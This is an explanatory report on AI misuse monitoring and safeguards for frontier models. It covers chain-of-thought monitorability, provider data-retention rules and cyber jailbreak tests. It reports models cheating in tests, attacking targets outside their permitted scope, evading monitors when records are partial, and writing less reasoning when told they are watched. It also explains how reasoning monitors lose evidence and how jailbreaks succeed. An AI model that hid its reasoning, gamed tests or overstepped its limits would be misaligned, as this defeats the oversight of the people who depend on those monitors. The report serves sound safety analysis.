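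Some of the differences between the two models are too small to support conclusions. In one test, Astra's apparent advantage depended mostly on two cases that the monitor missed for the earlier model. OpenAI reports results for outcome-property tests with as few as three cases of the behaviour, so one changed verdict can move the true positive rate by 33 percentage points. The overall decline is more reliable than any single comparison because it appears in many tests.

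Outsiders can repeat part of this work because OpenAI has published datasets and code from the suite. It has also added scores to the system cards of older models going back to o3. But testing a monitor of reasoning requires the reasoning itself. The 2025 study had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because their APIs supplied only summaries, and outsiders face the same obstacle with Astra.

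### How well models follow instructions about their reasoning

Controllability is easier to measure, because checking whether a text obeys an instruction does not require working out what the model was doing. OpenAI's earlier, more optimistic study of controllability used CoT-Control, a benchmark that researchers from OpenAI and several universities released in March 2026. The benchmark pairs an ordinary question or programming problem with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model may have to solve a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome" while it thinks, or do all its reasoning in lowercase. The score is the share of reasoning texts that obey the instruction.

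Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models scored between 0.1% and about 15.4% on more than 13,000 tasks. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports over 14,000 tasks and a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The articles may rely on different versions of the study. OpenAI's later description of the benchmark also gives the lower task count.

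The models evidently understood the instruction, since they complied between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time when it applied to their final answer instead of their reasoning. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, remarked that it had slipped, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control over their reasoning by at most four percentage points.

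Long reasoning is harder to control because each sentence is another chance for the model to break an instruction. Suppose a model breaks an instruction at random, on average once every 1,000 words. It will write 200 words without breaking it about 82% of the time, but 5,000 words less than 1% of the time. A model that writes less will therefore look more controllable even if it is no better at following instructions, so OpenAI compares models on reasoning of the same length.

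In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the older GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with the instructions in only 1.7% of cases. Compliance rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra at the same length. OpenAI found this last increase in all three sets of questions it used and for all eight types of instruction. Shorter texts cannot explain it. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible, although it was still looking for the cause when it released Astra.

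Two examples in the system card illustrate the higher score. In one, OpenAI asked the models to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning on a physics problem. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its reasoning discussing the rule and then broke it, while Astra followed it at once and kept its calculation readable. In the other, the models had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. GPT-5.5 Thinking named the person in its reasoning anyway, while Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

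The 60.9% therefore doesn't measure how often Astra can hide something from a monitor, since odd capital letters hide nothing. The trivia question is closer to the real worry, but Astra could recall the answer without any reasoning, and the description of the desk contained no secret reasoning. A monitor loses evidence when a model can both keep a subject out of its written reasoning and manage without writing about it. Both abilities increased together in Astra.

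### What Astra can solve without writing

On 2 December 2026, AISI followed up its May warnings with measurements from its pre-release model tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

To measure what models can do without written reasoning, AISI gives them mathematics problems to answer without writing down any steps. It estimates each problem's difficulty as the time a strong student would need, which is far longer than the model takes. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems that would take a student who does well in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached about 6 minutes.

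Other researchers got a similar result with a different set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task would take a human if Astra has a 50% chance of completing it without written reasoning. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly every task, which made it hard to distinguish a good score from a better one. AISI's earlier estimate for mathematics was 30 minutes rather than 40, but that difference hardly matters given such wide margins.

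The speed of the change is easier to establish. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably did both in September 2026. It improved especially on problems that need several steps in a row, which models used to need notes to solve.

Customers cannot turn off Astra's reasoning. OpenAI tested the model with reasoning disabled but said at release that it had no plans to offer that setting. In normal use, the model determines how much reasoning it writes, and the tests show how little written reasoning it could need.

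### Why long work still leaves a trace

Suppose a job would take a skilled person three hours. An older model that can do about 6 minutes' worth of such work at a time without notes has to write down around 30 intermediate results, while a newer one that can do 40 minutes' worth needs only four or five. For a ten-minute job, the older model has to write at least one note and the newer one may write none. Each note is a chance for the monitor to see where the work is going, so the monitor has far fewer chances with the newer model.

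This is a simplification, since real work does not divide into equal parts, but it explains why monitoring suffers most on short tasks when models write less. Reviewing a single login function might fit within 40 minutes. Finding a way through a company's whole network would take longer, and a model attempting it would still have to keep track of what it had tried and what it planned to do next.

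An agent can also keep intermediate results outside its written reasoning, by saving them in a file or relying on what its tools return. OpenAI and AISI rule this out in some of their tests by asking for an immediate answer, but nothing prevents it in an ordinary agent run. A monitor can still find the evidence in the agent's actions, but these often show what the agent did without showing why. OpenAI makes this point about subtle sabotage, which can look like an honest mistake, and it applies at least as much to dual-use security work.

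AISI asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning and found that recent models did this better than earlier ones. According to 凤凰网, they still had great difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

In simulations by OpenAI and AISI, recent models went undetected more often than earlier models did when monitors had only part of the record. In AISI's simulation, monitors still caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in detection will reverse by itself.

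AISI was studying misbehaving models, but its work also suggests that reasoning monitors are likely to remain more useful to providers for long agent runs than for single questions.

### Models that suspect a test

The results above depend on models behaving in tests much as they would elsewhere, but many models now write that they may be in a test. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests before release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

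Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of runs at the high setting. Because Astra's rates were high and Apollo had only three days for its tests, it does not regard how little misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence that Astra is well aligned.

Models are less likely to suspect a test in ordinary work. Exame describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 that compared how six models behaved in one test and in real use of Codex, the company's coding agent. The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of the test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions. They can evidently tell tests from real use to some extent, but they sometimes suspect a test during real use.

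Tests can understate or exaggerate how badly a model would behave in real use. A model may act more carefully when it thinks someone is grading it, or more carelessly if it believes that nothing around it is real. AISI faced this problem when Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope in simulated security exercises. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not say how far this influenced Astra's behaviour.

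A model may also break rules when it is wrong about being in a simulation. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies described real parts of their surroundings as simulated and then went beyond what their instructions allowed.

OpenAI examined whether awareness of being tested explained why Astra received fewer serious flags than its predecessor (34 against 73) in the simulation of employees' coding work. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. In tasks where neither model's reasoning showed it, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness expressed in the written reasoning therefore does not account for the improvement, but unwritten awareness might account for some of it, and this method cannot detect that.

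Models can also leave less evidence when they know they are being monitored. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write disproportionately less. Later models may well learn from their training data that OpenAI monitors their tool use, and could then respond the same way without being told.

### What the scores leave out

Many of these tests, including CoT-Control, AISI's test of omitted content and OpenAI's sabotage tests, instruct the model to leave something out or hide it. They measure what a model can do when asked, and AISI's report gives no figures for how often models do this in actual use. The suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* is more informative about ordinary behaviour because most of its tests do not ask the model to conceal anything. Astra's scores fell on that suite too.

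AISI's July study of cheating also did not ask models to hide anything. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, each of which AISI ran 475 times. Claude Mythos Preview broke the rules least often, in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1%. AISI treats these rates as minimums because the automated monitor it used to find cases may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat more. Some models wrote hardly any reasoning about the step where they cheated, so incomplete reasoning was already a problem before Astra.

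Some tests also remove protections that a customer would face. AISI's simulation of escapes from a restricted environment used a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. Even so, the model refused to take part in 64% of runs. AISI excludes these refusals from its published success rate, so the success rate across all runs is little more than a third of that figure. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring the monitor, which can only catch a model that tries something, but the published rate would be a poor estimate of what a customer could achieve with the released product.

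None of the tests measures how often customers' misuse goes undetected. Measuring that would require independent knowledge of which customers meant harm, comparable to what the three types of test provide about models. A provider usually knows that a real customer meant harm only if it has already caught them or a victim has come forward.

A provider could get around this by paying people to pose as customers, some with harmful aims and some with innocent ones, and sending their requests through its normal monitoring. Because it would know each tester's assigned aim, it could calculate the same score for judgements of the user's purpose instead of the model's conduct. The result would depend on how well the testers imitated real criminals, particularly patient ones who spread their work over many accounts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques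 are poorly understood even for models' own behaviour, where testers can set up as many known cases as they like.

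## Why access through an API hides a user's purpose

Even if a provider could perfectly understand a model's reasoning, it would still be unsure what many of its customers intend, because much of what distinguishes an attacker from a defender never passes through the API. Other evidence does reach the provider, but in pieces too small to mean much or in volumes too large for anyone to read. More capable models make several of these limits worse, but not all of them.

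### Permission lies outside the conversation

Companies hire security specialists to break into their systems and report how they did it. This work, called penetration testing, can produce the same requests to a model as a real break-in. It is legal because the owner permits it, usually in a signed document that lists the systems the specialist may attack. A user can paste that document into the conversation, but the provider can't easily tell whether it is genuine, whether the person typing is the specialist it names, or whether the system under attack belongs to the client.

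Account records can mislead too. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some of the misuse the company has seen involved logins stolen from business customers. A thief may then be using an account that belongs to a reputable bank with years of paid invoices.

Users of older models had to direct the work step by step, and the provider could learn something about their purpose from each instruction. OpenAI rates Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When a user types one sentence and comes back the next day, the provider has much less evidence of what the user intends. The tool calls still show what the agent did and to which system, so the provider loses more evidence about the user's purpose than about the agent's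 actions.

A wrong guess about a user's purpose does more harm when the model is more capable, whether the provider helps an intruder or turns away a hospital trying to repair its network. Such a model may pick up hints that an older one missed, but only if the conversation contains them. The more direct remedy is to ask customers for proof before the work starts and reserve the riskiest capabilities for those who pass vetting.

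### Each provider sees part of the project

In an example OpenAI gave journalists, reported in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question looks like ordinary research. An OpenAI representative quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* said that together they may show an attempted cyber attack.

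A provider can link these conversations if they come from one account and the provider has kept a record of them. Conversations spread across several accounts are harder to link, because the provider first needs a reason to think the accounts belong together. Misuse that providers have detected sometimes involves networks of accounts. If the user takes part of the work to another company's model, neither company has the whole record. Rao and colleagues list the lack of information sharing about incidents among the problems that affect every kind of AI monitoring, and they list logging across distributed infrastructure as a separate difficulty.

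Greater capability might make some users' purposes easier to see. Older models could manage only small steps, so a large project was spread across dozens of conversations. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1, which it released at the end of August, can undertake coding projects lasting several days with little oversight (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). A provider that watches such a run from start to finish sees more of the project in one place than it would have a year earlier. This won't help with people who deliberately divide their work, who are probably the ones a misuse team most wants to find.

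### When the monitor knows less than the model

OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of Astra's tool use. Providers generally save money by screening with small models first, but a small model may not be able to interpret what a much larger one is doing.

This mattered less with older models, because a monitor could learn to recognise well-known attacks from examples, much as antivirus software recognises known viruses. But those examples don't include attacks on flaws that nobody has seen before. To notice that a few lines of code exploit such a flaw, a monitor has to work out why those lines are dangerous, which takes some of the same skill as writing them.

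Still, recognising an attack is often easier than carrying one out. If an agent gets into a database without a password, the monitor may not identify the technique, but it can detect from the tool's reply that the agent is now reading customer records. The provider can also send suspicious cases to its best model, which is as skilled as the one under review, though closely related models may share the blind spots that AISI warned about.

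The skill gap tends to widen when a provider releases a new model and narrow when it upgrades its monitors. A provider with enough money can keep the gap small, but that would do little to reveal a user's purpose. Even the best penetration tester could read the accounting firm's request to check its login code, explain every flaw in the code, and still not know whether the person asking had stolen it.

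### More than people can read

An agent that works for two days might produce 400,000 words of reasoning, tool calls and results. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need almost 27 hours to read it once. If a customer ran 50 such agents, reading all their output would take one reviewer about eight months of full-time work. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would also show that there is too much text for people to review, and the amount grows as models become able to work unattended for longer.

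Rao and colleagues treat the right balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question. The answer depends heavily on what share of the monitor's flags are correct, and that share falls as malicious requests become rarer.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider receives 10 million security-related requests in a month, 100 of them are malicious, and its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These numbers are also invented, and the recall is probably higher than a real monitor would achieve.

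The monitor flags 95 of the 100 malicious requests. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 100,000. Only about 1 flag in 1,000 is right. In general:

share of flags that are right = (recall × malicious requests) / (recall × malicious requests + false-positive rate × harmless requests)

Harmless requests here outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. Raising the recall to 100% would add only five correct flags to the existing 100,000. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would cut the harmless flags to about 1,000, and about 1 flag in 12 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, the month's review time would fall from more than 8,000 hours to about 90.

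Passing each flag to a second monitor with the same error rates would probably remove fewer false alarms than those rates suggest, because the two monitors are unlikely to make their mistakes independently. If they did, the second would clear 99 of every 100 false alarms, and the pair would have a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a recall of about 90%. But a penetration tester's request that looks like an attack to the first monitor will look like one to the second too. Adding monitors removes random errors fairly well, but it can't remove errors caused by missing information.

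Better models affect this calculation indirectly. They are more useful to defenders, so legitimate security work should grow. If harmless requests doubled to 20 million while malicious ones stayed at 100, only about 1 flag in 2,100 would be correct at the original 1% false-alarm rate. If both doubled, the share of correct flags would not change. The provider may also decide that missing five malicious requests is no longer acceptable when each could do more damage, and set the monitor to flag more readily, which would give the same reviewers more false alarms to check.

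### Judging accounts instead of requests

Much of the problem comes from judging requests one at a time. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and that five of these accounts send all the malicious requests, 20 each. With the 1% false-positive rate, a legitimate account gets one false flag a month on average, while each malicious account gets about 20 flags, nearly all of them correct.

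The provider now reviews only accounts with at least ten flags. If false alarms fell at random, an honest account would have less than one chance in ten million of reaching ten, so reviewers would see the five malicious accounts and almost certainly no others. The monitor would then be correct nearly every time, up from once in 1,000.

False alarms tend to be concentrated in certain accounts. Suppose 200 of the honest accounts belong to penetration-testing firms, and the monitor wrongly flags a fifth of their requests, so that they also collect about 20 flags each. Reviewers then see about 205 accounts, of which five, or about 1 in 40, are malicious. That is much worse than the ideal case but still a manageable amount of work for a month. A reviewer can also consider information that no single request contains, such as the customer's business and history, and can ask the customer to explain.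 Google Cloud's rules for the most capable Claude models it resells allow its staff to contact the customer for clarification.

Account review works badly against someone who spreads the same 100 requests over 100 accounts. Each account would collect about two flags, and about a quarter of honest accounts get two or more by chance. The provider would have to find some other sign that the accounts belong to the same person.

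It would also have to keep some record of past behaviour. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research says in CBINews' *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, that no system can detect behaviour over time without one. In the example with five malicious accounts, a running count of flags would be enough, and the provider could delete the requests themselves. A count fails in OpenAI's example because no single question would be flagged. To detect that pattern, a monitor needs the text of the earlier conversations or at least a summary of it.

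### What providers and resellers keep

How much usage data a provider can keep depends on its contracts and on whether the customer bought access directly or through a cloud company that resells the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, resells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock.

The table compares the published rules as of autumn 2026. It draws on OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Google Cloud's pages about abuse monitoring, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers.

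| Seller and models | What it keeps | Who may read it | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own models | Requests and answers for up to 30 days by default, longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | No staff under zero data retention; staff may read flagged content from customers placed under "Safety Retention" | Customers need approval; OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers |
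| Anthropic, Claude Mythos and Fable from version 5 | All requests and answers for at least 30 days by default | A small group of approved reviewers, for example when automated systems flag something | A temporary option for eligible Fable customers |
| Google Cloud, Google's models | Google may log prompts to detect abuse | Google lists separate rules for "Google Frontier Models" | Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from standard logging by default |
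| Google Cloud, Claude Mythos and Fable | Prompts, under rules for "Advanced AI" | Authorised Google staff may assess flagged prompts | May not be possible |
| AWS, OpenAI's closed models | Only traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems examine it | Eligible customers may request it |
| AWS, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems examine it | Anthropic's temporary option for eligible customers |

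Google Cloud may keep its standard logs the longest, for up to 90 days according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. IntuitionLabs also counts eight areas that a customer has to check before a workload on Google Cloud retains no data, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* confirms that customers must take specific steps in each. A company can therefore wrongly believe that it has zero retention.

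For finding misuse, the most important difference in the table is between keeping all traffic and keeping only flagged traffic. On Bedrock, the text of a request to an OpenAI model is kept for abuse detection only if the classifier flags it. In the base-rate example, the five malicious requests that the monitor missed would not be kept, and neither would any project made up of individually innocent questions. For Fable, AWS also keeps unflagged requests, so a later review might find them.

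Anthropic applies the strictest rule, which covers models whose abilities, for example in computer security, are a substantial step up and create elevated risk if misused. By November the list of "covered" models held three versions each of Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and Fable, the version on general sale with extra safeguards. The 30-day rule applies to these models on every cloud. The temporary exemption is only for Fable and covers customers' own internal applications, so the most cyber-capable models have the fewest exceptions. OpenAI decides case by case and tells the customer in writing before it removes zero retention for a model.

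The location of the records has also changed. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, AWS told customers that using it meant sharing their data with Anthropic, which required 30 days of storage and human review. Under Anthropic's current rules, data from Bedrock stays inside AWS, and data from Google's service stays inside Google Cloud. This is better for confidentiality, but if one person works through both clouds, no one can see that they are doing so until someone passes signals between the two. If an account set to zero retention calls a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request and returns an error, so customers can't avoid storage by accident.

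### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, a provider still checks each request as it arrives and knows who the customer is. Anthropic states that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, including that of exempt customers. If an image may show child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps it for manual review regardless of the contract. Some of OpenAI's services are also ineligible for zero retention. A customer can have it when its own software runs an agent and calls the model for each step, but not when it uses OpenAI's separate agents service.

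Without stored traffic, a provider can't search last week's requests with a better monitor or check whether its model was used in a break-in that a victim reports later. A 30-day log helps with such a report only if the victim notices the break-in within a month. Anthropic argues that it needs stored data to find state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, but it offers no figures for how much more it catches that way.

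OpenAI and Anthropic are now both trying to get the benefits of a stored record without holding it themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented them as opposites in August, but their positions have since moved closer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps the text on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's own computers under an encryption key that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns, and the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which the company planned to introduce in phases from the autumn, also lets customers store the record in their own cloud accounts and sends them the flags. Anthropic's default was still to retain data for 30 days in November, despite Willing's headline that it was dropping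 its retention requirement.

The new systems work much better for some kinds of misuse than others. If a thief has stolen a bank's login, or a bank employee is misusing the model, the bank's security team is the right group to alert because it knows its staff and has every reason to act. If the customer itself is the attacker, the full alert goes to the suspect. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives, and Anthropic can withdraw a customer's exemption from storage, but both have little information unless the customer chooses to share more. In these cases, the companies have to rely mostly on approving customers in advance.

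False alarms are also harder to clear when a reviewer can't read the request. With only 1 flag in 12 correct, reading the requests would often let a reviewer clear the other 11, which isn't possible knowing only that an alert was "severe" and concerned computer security. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details of how the system would handle false positives, beyond letting customers appeal and choose to share information. Gogia says the customer has the details of the case while OpenAI has only the alert. In his view, zero retention moves the burden of investigation rather than removing it.

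### The case for keeping less

Many customers have good reason to resist storage because they handle privileged legal advice, patients' records or unpublished financial results, and strict rules govern who may see such material. Anthropic says it heard this from more than 100 business customers while designing its new system. Channel Insider quotes a risk report in which Anthropic had predicted that mandatory storage would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Willing reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the new models because of the storage requirement.

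Logs kept to catch attackers can also help them if they are stolen. When the accounting firm asks a model to check its login code, the log contains the code and a list of its weak points, possibly before the firm has fixed any of them. A thief who broke into a provider's logs would find such lists for thousands of companies.

Governments can ask for users' text too, but a provider can hand over only what it has kept. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 75 and disclosed data in response to 62. The figures cover all its services, so they don't show how many requests concerned business customers.

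The base-rate example also counts against human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, staff would read about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one, and most of the people whose work they read would be honest security specialists. A provider that can't lower that rate has a weak case for reading its customers' traffic. Anthropic's restrictions, including an access log that reviewers can't alter, limit abuse by staff but don't reduce the proportion of harmless requests they read.

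More capable models strengthen both sides of the disagreement. An agent that works across a company's documents, code and email exposes far more confidential material than a chatbot answering single questions, and it gives an intruder far more help. Letting the customer keep the record is a sensible compromise for established, well-vetted businesses. When an unknown customer is using the most cyber-capable models, the case seems stronger for letting the provider keep a short record, if automated systems read it first and people see little of it.

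### Models that users run themselves

A provider can only monitor requests that reach it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained network for anyone to download. A user can run it on a private computer, where the developer can't link requests to a named account or screen them with a classifier. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but the user can undo that with further training, and the developer can't recall copies that have already been downloaded.

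A cloud company could monitor an open-weight model that it hosts. AWS stores flagged traffic by default for OpenAI's closed models but chooses not to for its open-weight ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Stricter rules for hosted open-weight models might catch careless users, but more careful ones could download the same files and run them elsewhere. Honest customers might also leave. For example, a hospital that can't accept a 30-day log has a lawful reason to prefer a model on its own machines.

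Open-weight models limit misuse monitoring less when they lag further behind the best closed models. While they lag, an attacker who wants to avoid a provider's monitors has to accept a weaker model, so monitoring does some good even against people who avoid the API. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a particular kind of attack, a provider can still refuse to help with that attack, but can't prevent it even by monitoring its own API perfectly.

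## Tests of the safeguards against cyber misuse

A provider that can't tell why a customer wants help with an attack can still refuse that help to everyone, or reserve it for customers who have proved who they are. Either way, it needs safeguards that detect dangerous requests and withstand attempts to get around them. Each failure of these safeguards can do more damage as models get better at attacking computers.

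### High and Critical capability

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards each level requires. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this category in February 2026.

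A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In principle, someone with little technical skill could use such a model to do work that used to take a team of specialists.

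OpenAI classed Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release. Some of the evidence came from tests in which security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's sandbox, the barrier that should contain a malicious web page. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the released version, which took another 12 hours.

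In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates as High. But Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges, so Critical status doesn't mean that it can break into anything. Irregular estimates that each solution cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. That may matter as much for misuse as the success rate, because an attacker could try more targets on the same budget.

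Much of this ability has since reached a cheaper model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives results from an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine. GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choosing in 31.5% of attempts. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 53.5% and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%. Sol costs about a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra did at launch. OpenAI rates both new models as Critical, so the company now has to protect a product for everyday work as carefully as its flagship.

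### What Critical status required

OpenAI had to tighten its controls on Astra before it was sure of the model's capability level. In August it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures OpenAI had begun introducing during development, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

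To release Astra, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" from malicious customers and from Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. They relied on a longer safeguards report that OpenAI keeps confidential, partly because the details could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore check some of the test results but not the judgement that they were good enough.

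"Severe harm" also sets a high bar for what counts as a failure. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios for cyber attacks are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. Safeguards that prevent these could still miss a smaller crime, such as a hacker stealing from a single accounting firm. OpenAI assesses risk across a whole campaign instead of a single answer, and acknowledges that a user can combine individually permissible steps into something harmful.

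### From the request to the account

Suppose the firm's programmer has found a flaw in the login code and asks Astra for a working attack, to convince a sceptical manager that the repair is urgent.

Astra may refuse to help with cyber misuse. OpenAI trains it to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers, using simulated agent tasks, some of which are based on real traffic. For risky accounts, OpenAI can switch on stricter behaviour, which makes Astra refuse most dual-use security requests. OpenAI's monitors also consider more context for these accounts.

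If Astra doesn't refuse a request, classifiers check the exchange. A fast one determines whether the subject is computer security or biology. If so, a slower model, trained to compare answers with OpenAI's list of threats, decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, probes on Astra's internal activity can also interrupt an answer midway while another check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI has to train and tune these probes for each model because the patterns of internal activity differ between models.

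The classifiers also block some work that defenders do, including large-scale automated searches for flaws and the development of attacks that combine several flaws. OpenAI allows this work only for vetted users with trusted access.

Another monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions while it works, and can pause or end a run. It looks for actions that go beyond the user's instructions. If a criminal asks for a break-in and the agent carries it out, the agent has followed its instructions, so the misuse classifiers have to catch the request. The monitor also doesn't approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it reacts. Its coverage depends on how the customer connects to the model.

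Repeated flags can lead to action against the account. Before suspending a user, OpenAI may add monitoring, tighten blocking or suggest that they apply for trusted access. It calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" for dual-use work.

Anthropic and Google use broadly similar layers of safeguards. Anthropic's include the real-time classifiers and account enforcement described earlier. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers model training, safeguards during use, account enforcement and trusted access, and treats coverage and resistance to attack as separate questions. This distinction is useful because a classifier may recognise every ordinary request for malicious software but fail when someone disguises the request, or it may resist every disguise but miss a whole class of attack.

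### What the tests used and found

The Astra card contains several tests of these layers. This section includes the biology test, run by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, because it measures errors in both directions.

| Test | Who ran it | What it used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks | OpenAI | Prompts written by attacking models, with the classifiers switched off | Astra refused 91.5% of cyber prompts; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
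| Misuse monitor | OpenAI | Borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and invented examples | About as good as for GPT-5.5 |
| Known jailbreaks and variations | OpenAI | Earlier attacks on Astra with its safeguards on | No successful exploits on the benchmark |
| Search for new jailbreaks | OpenAI | Automated attackers that could see Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' rules | Some gave help with developing exploits; OpenAI added protections |
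| Outside jailbreak tests | Four private companies | Human and automated attacks, with feedback on which layer had blocked them | None met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak |
| Biology requests | SecureBio | Requests that Astra should refuse and harmless ones | Refused 82.9% of the first kind and allowed 95.3% of the second |

Fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 8.5% of the cyber prompts against Astra, compared with 41% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The margins of error run from 5.6% to 11.6% for Astra and from 35.9% to 46.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance can't explain the gap. But the comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the attacking models had been used against earlier GPT models. OpenAI says that the older models' poor results are therefore expected and don't represent ordinary traffic.

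A real attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. OpenAI's test with attackers who adapt over several turns accounts for repeated attempts, because the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of them. Astra improved on this test too. In production, a persistent attacker would also face the classifiers and might lose their account.

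The misuse monitor matters most for whether OpenAI can see misuse, because it is meant to recognise harmful requests from customers. OpenAI reports no clear improvement in the monitor since GPT-5.5, although Astra is far more capable. This isn't necessarily alarming, because a monitor that already catches most test cases has little room to improve, and OpenAI has put its recent effort into the model's own refusals.

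The composition of the test set is a bigger problem. The investigators' cases are misuse that OpenAI had already noticed, the borderline cases looked suspicious enough for someone to select, and the invented cases reflect what its staff can imagine. A perfect score would show that the monitor recognises known kinds of harmful request, but not how much unfamiliar misuse it misses or how often a customer assembles an attack from requests that all look harmless.

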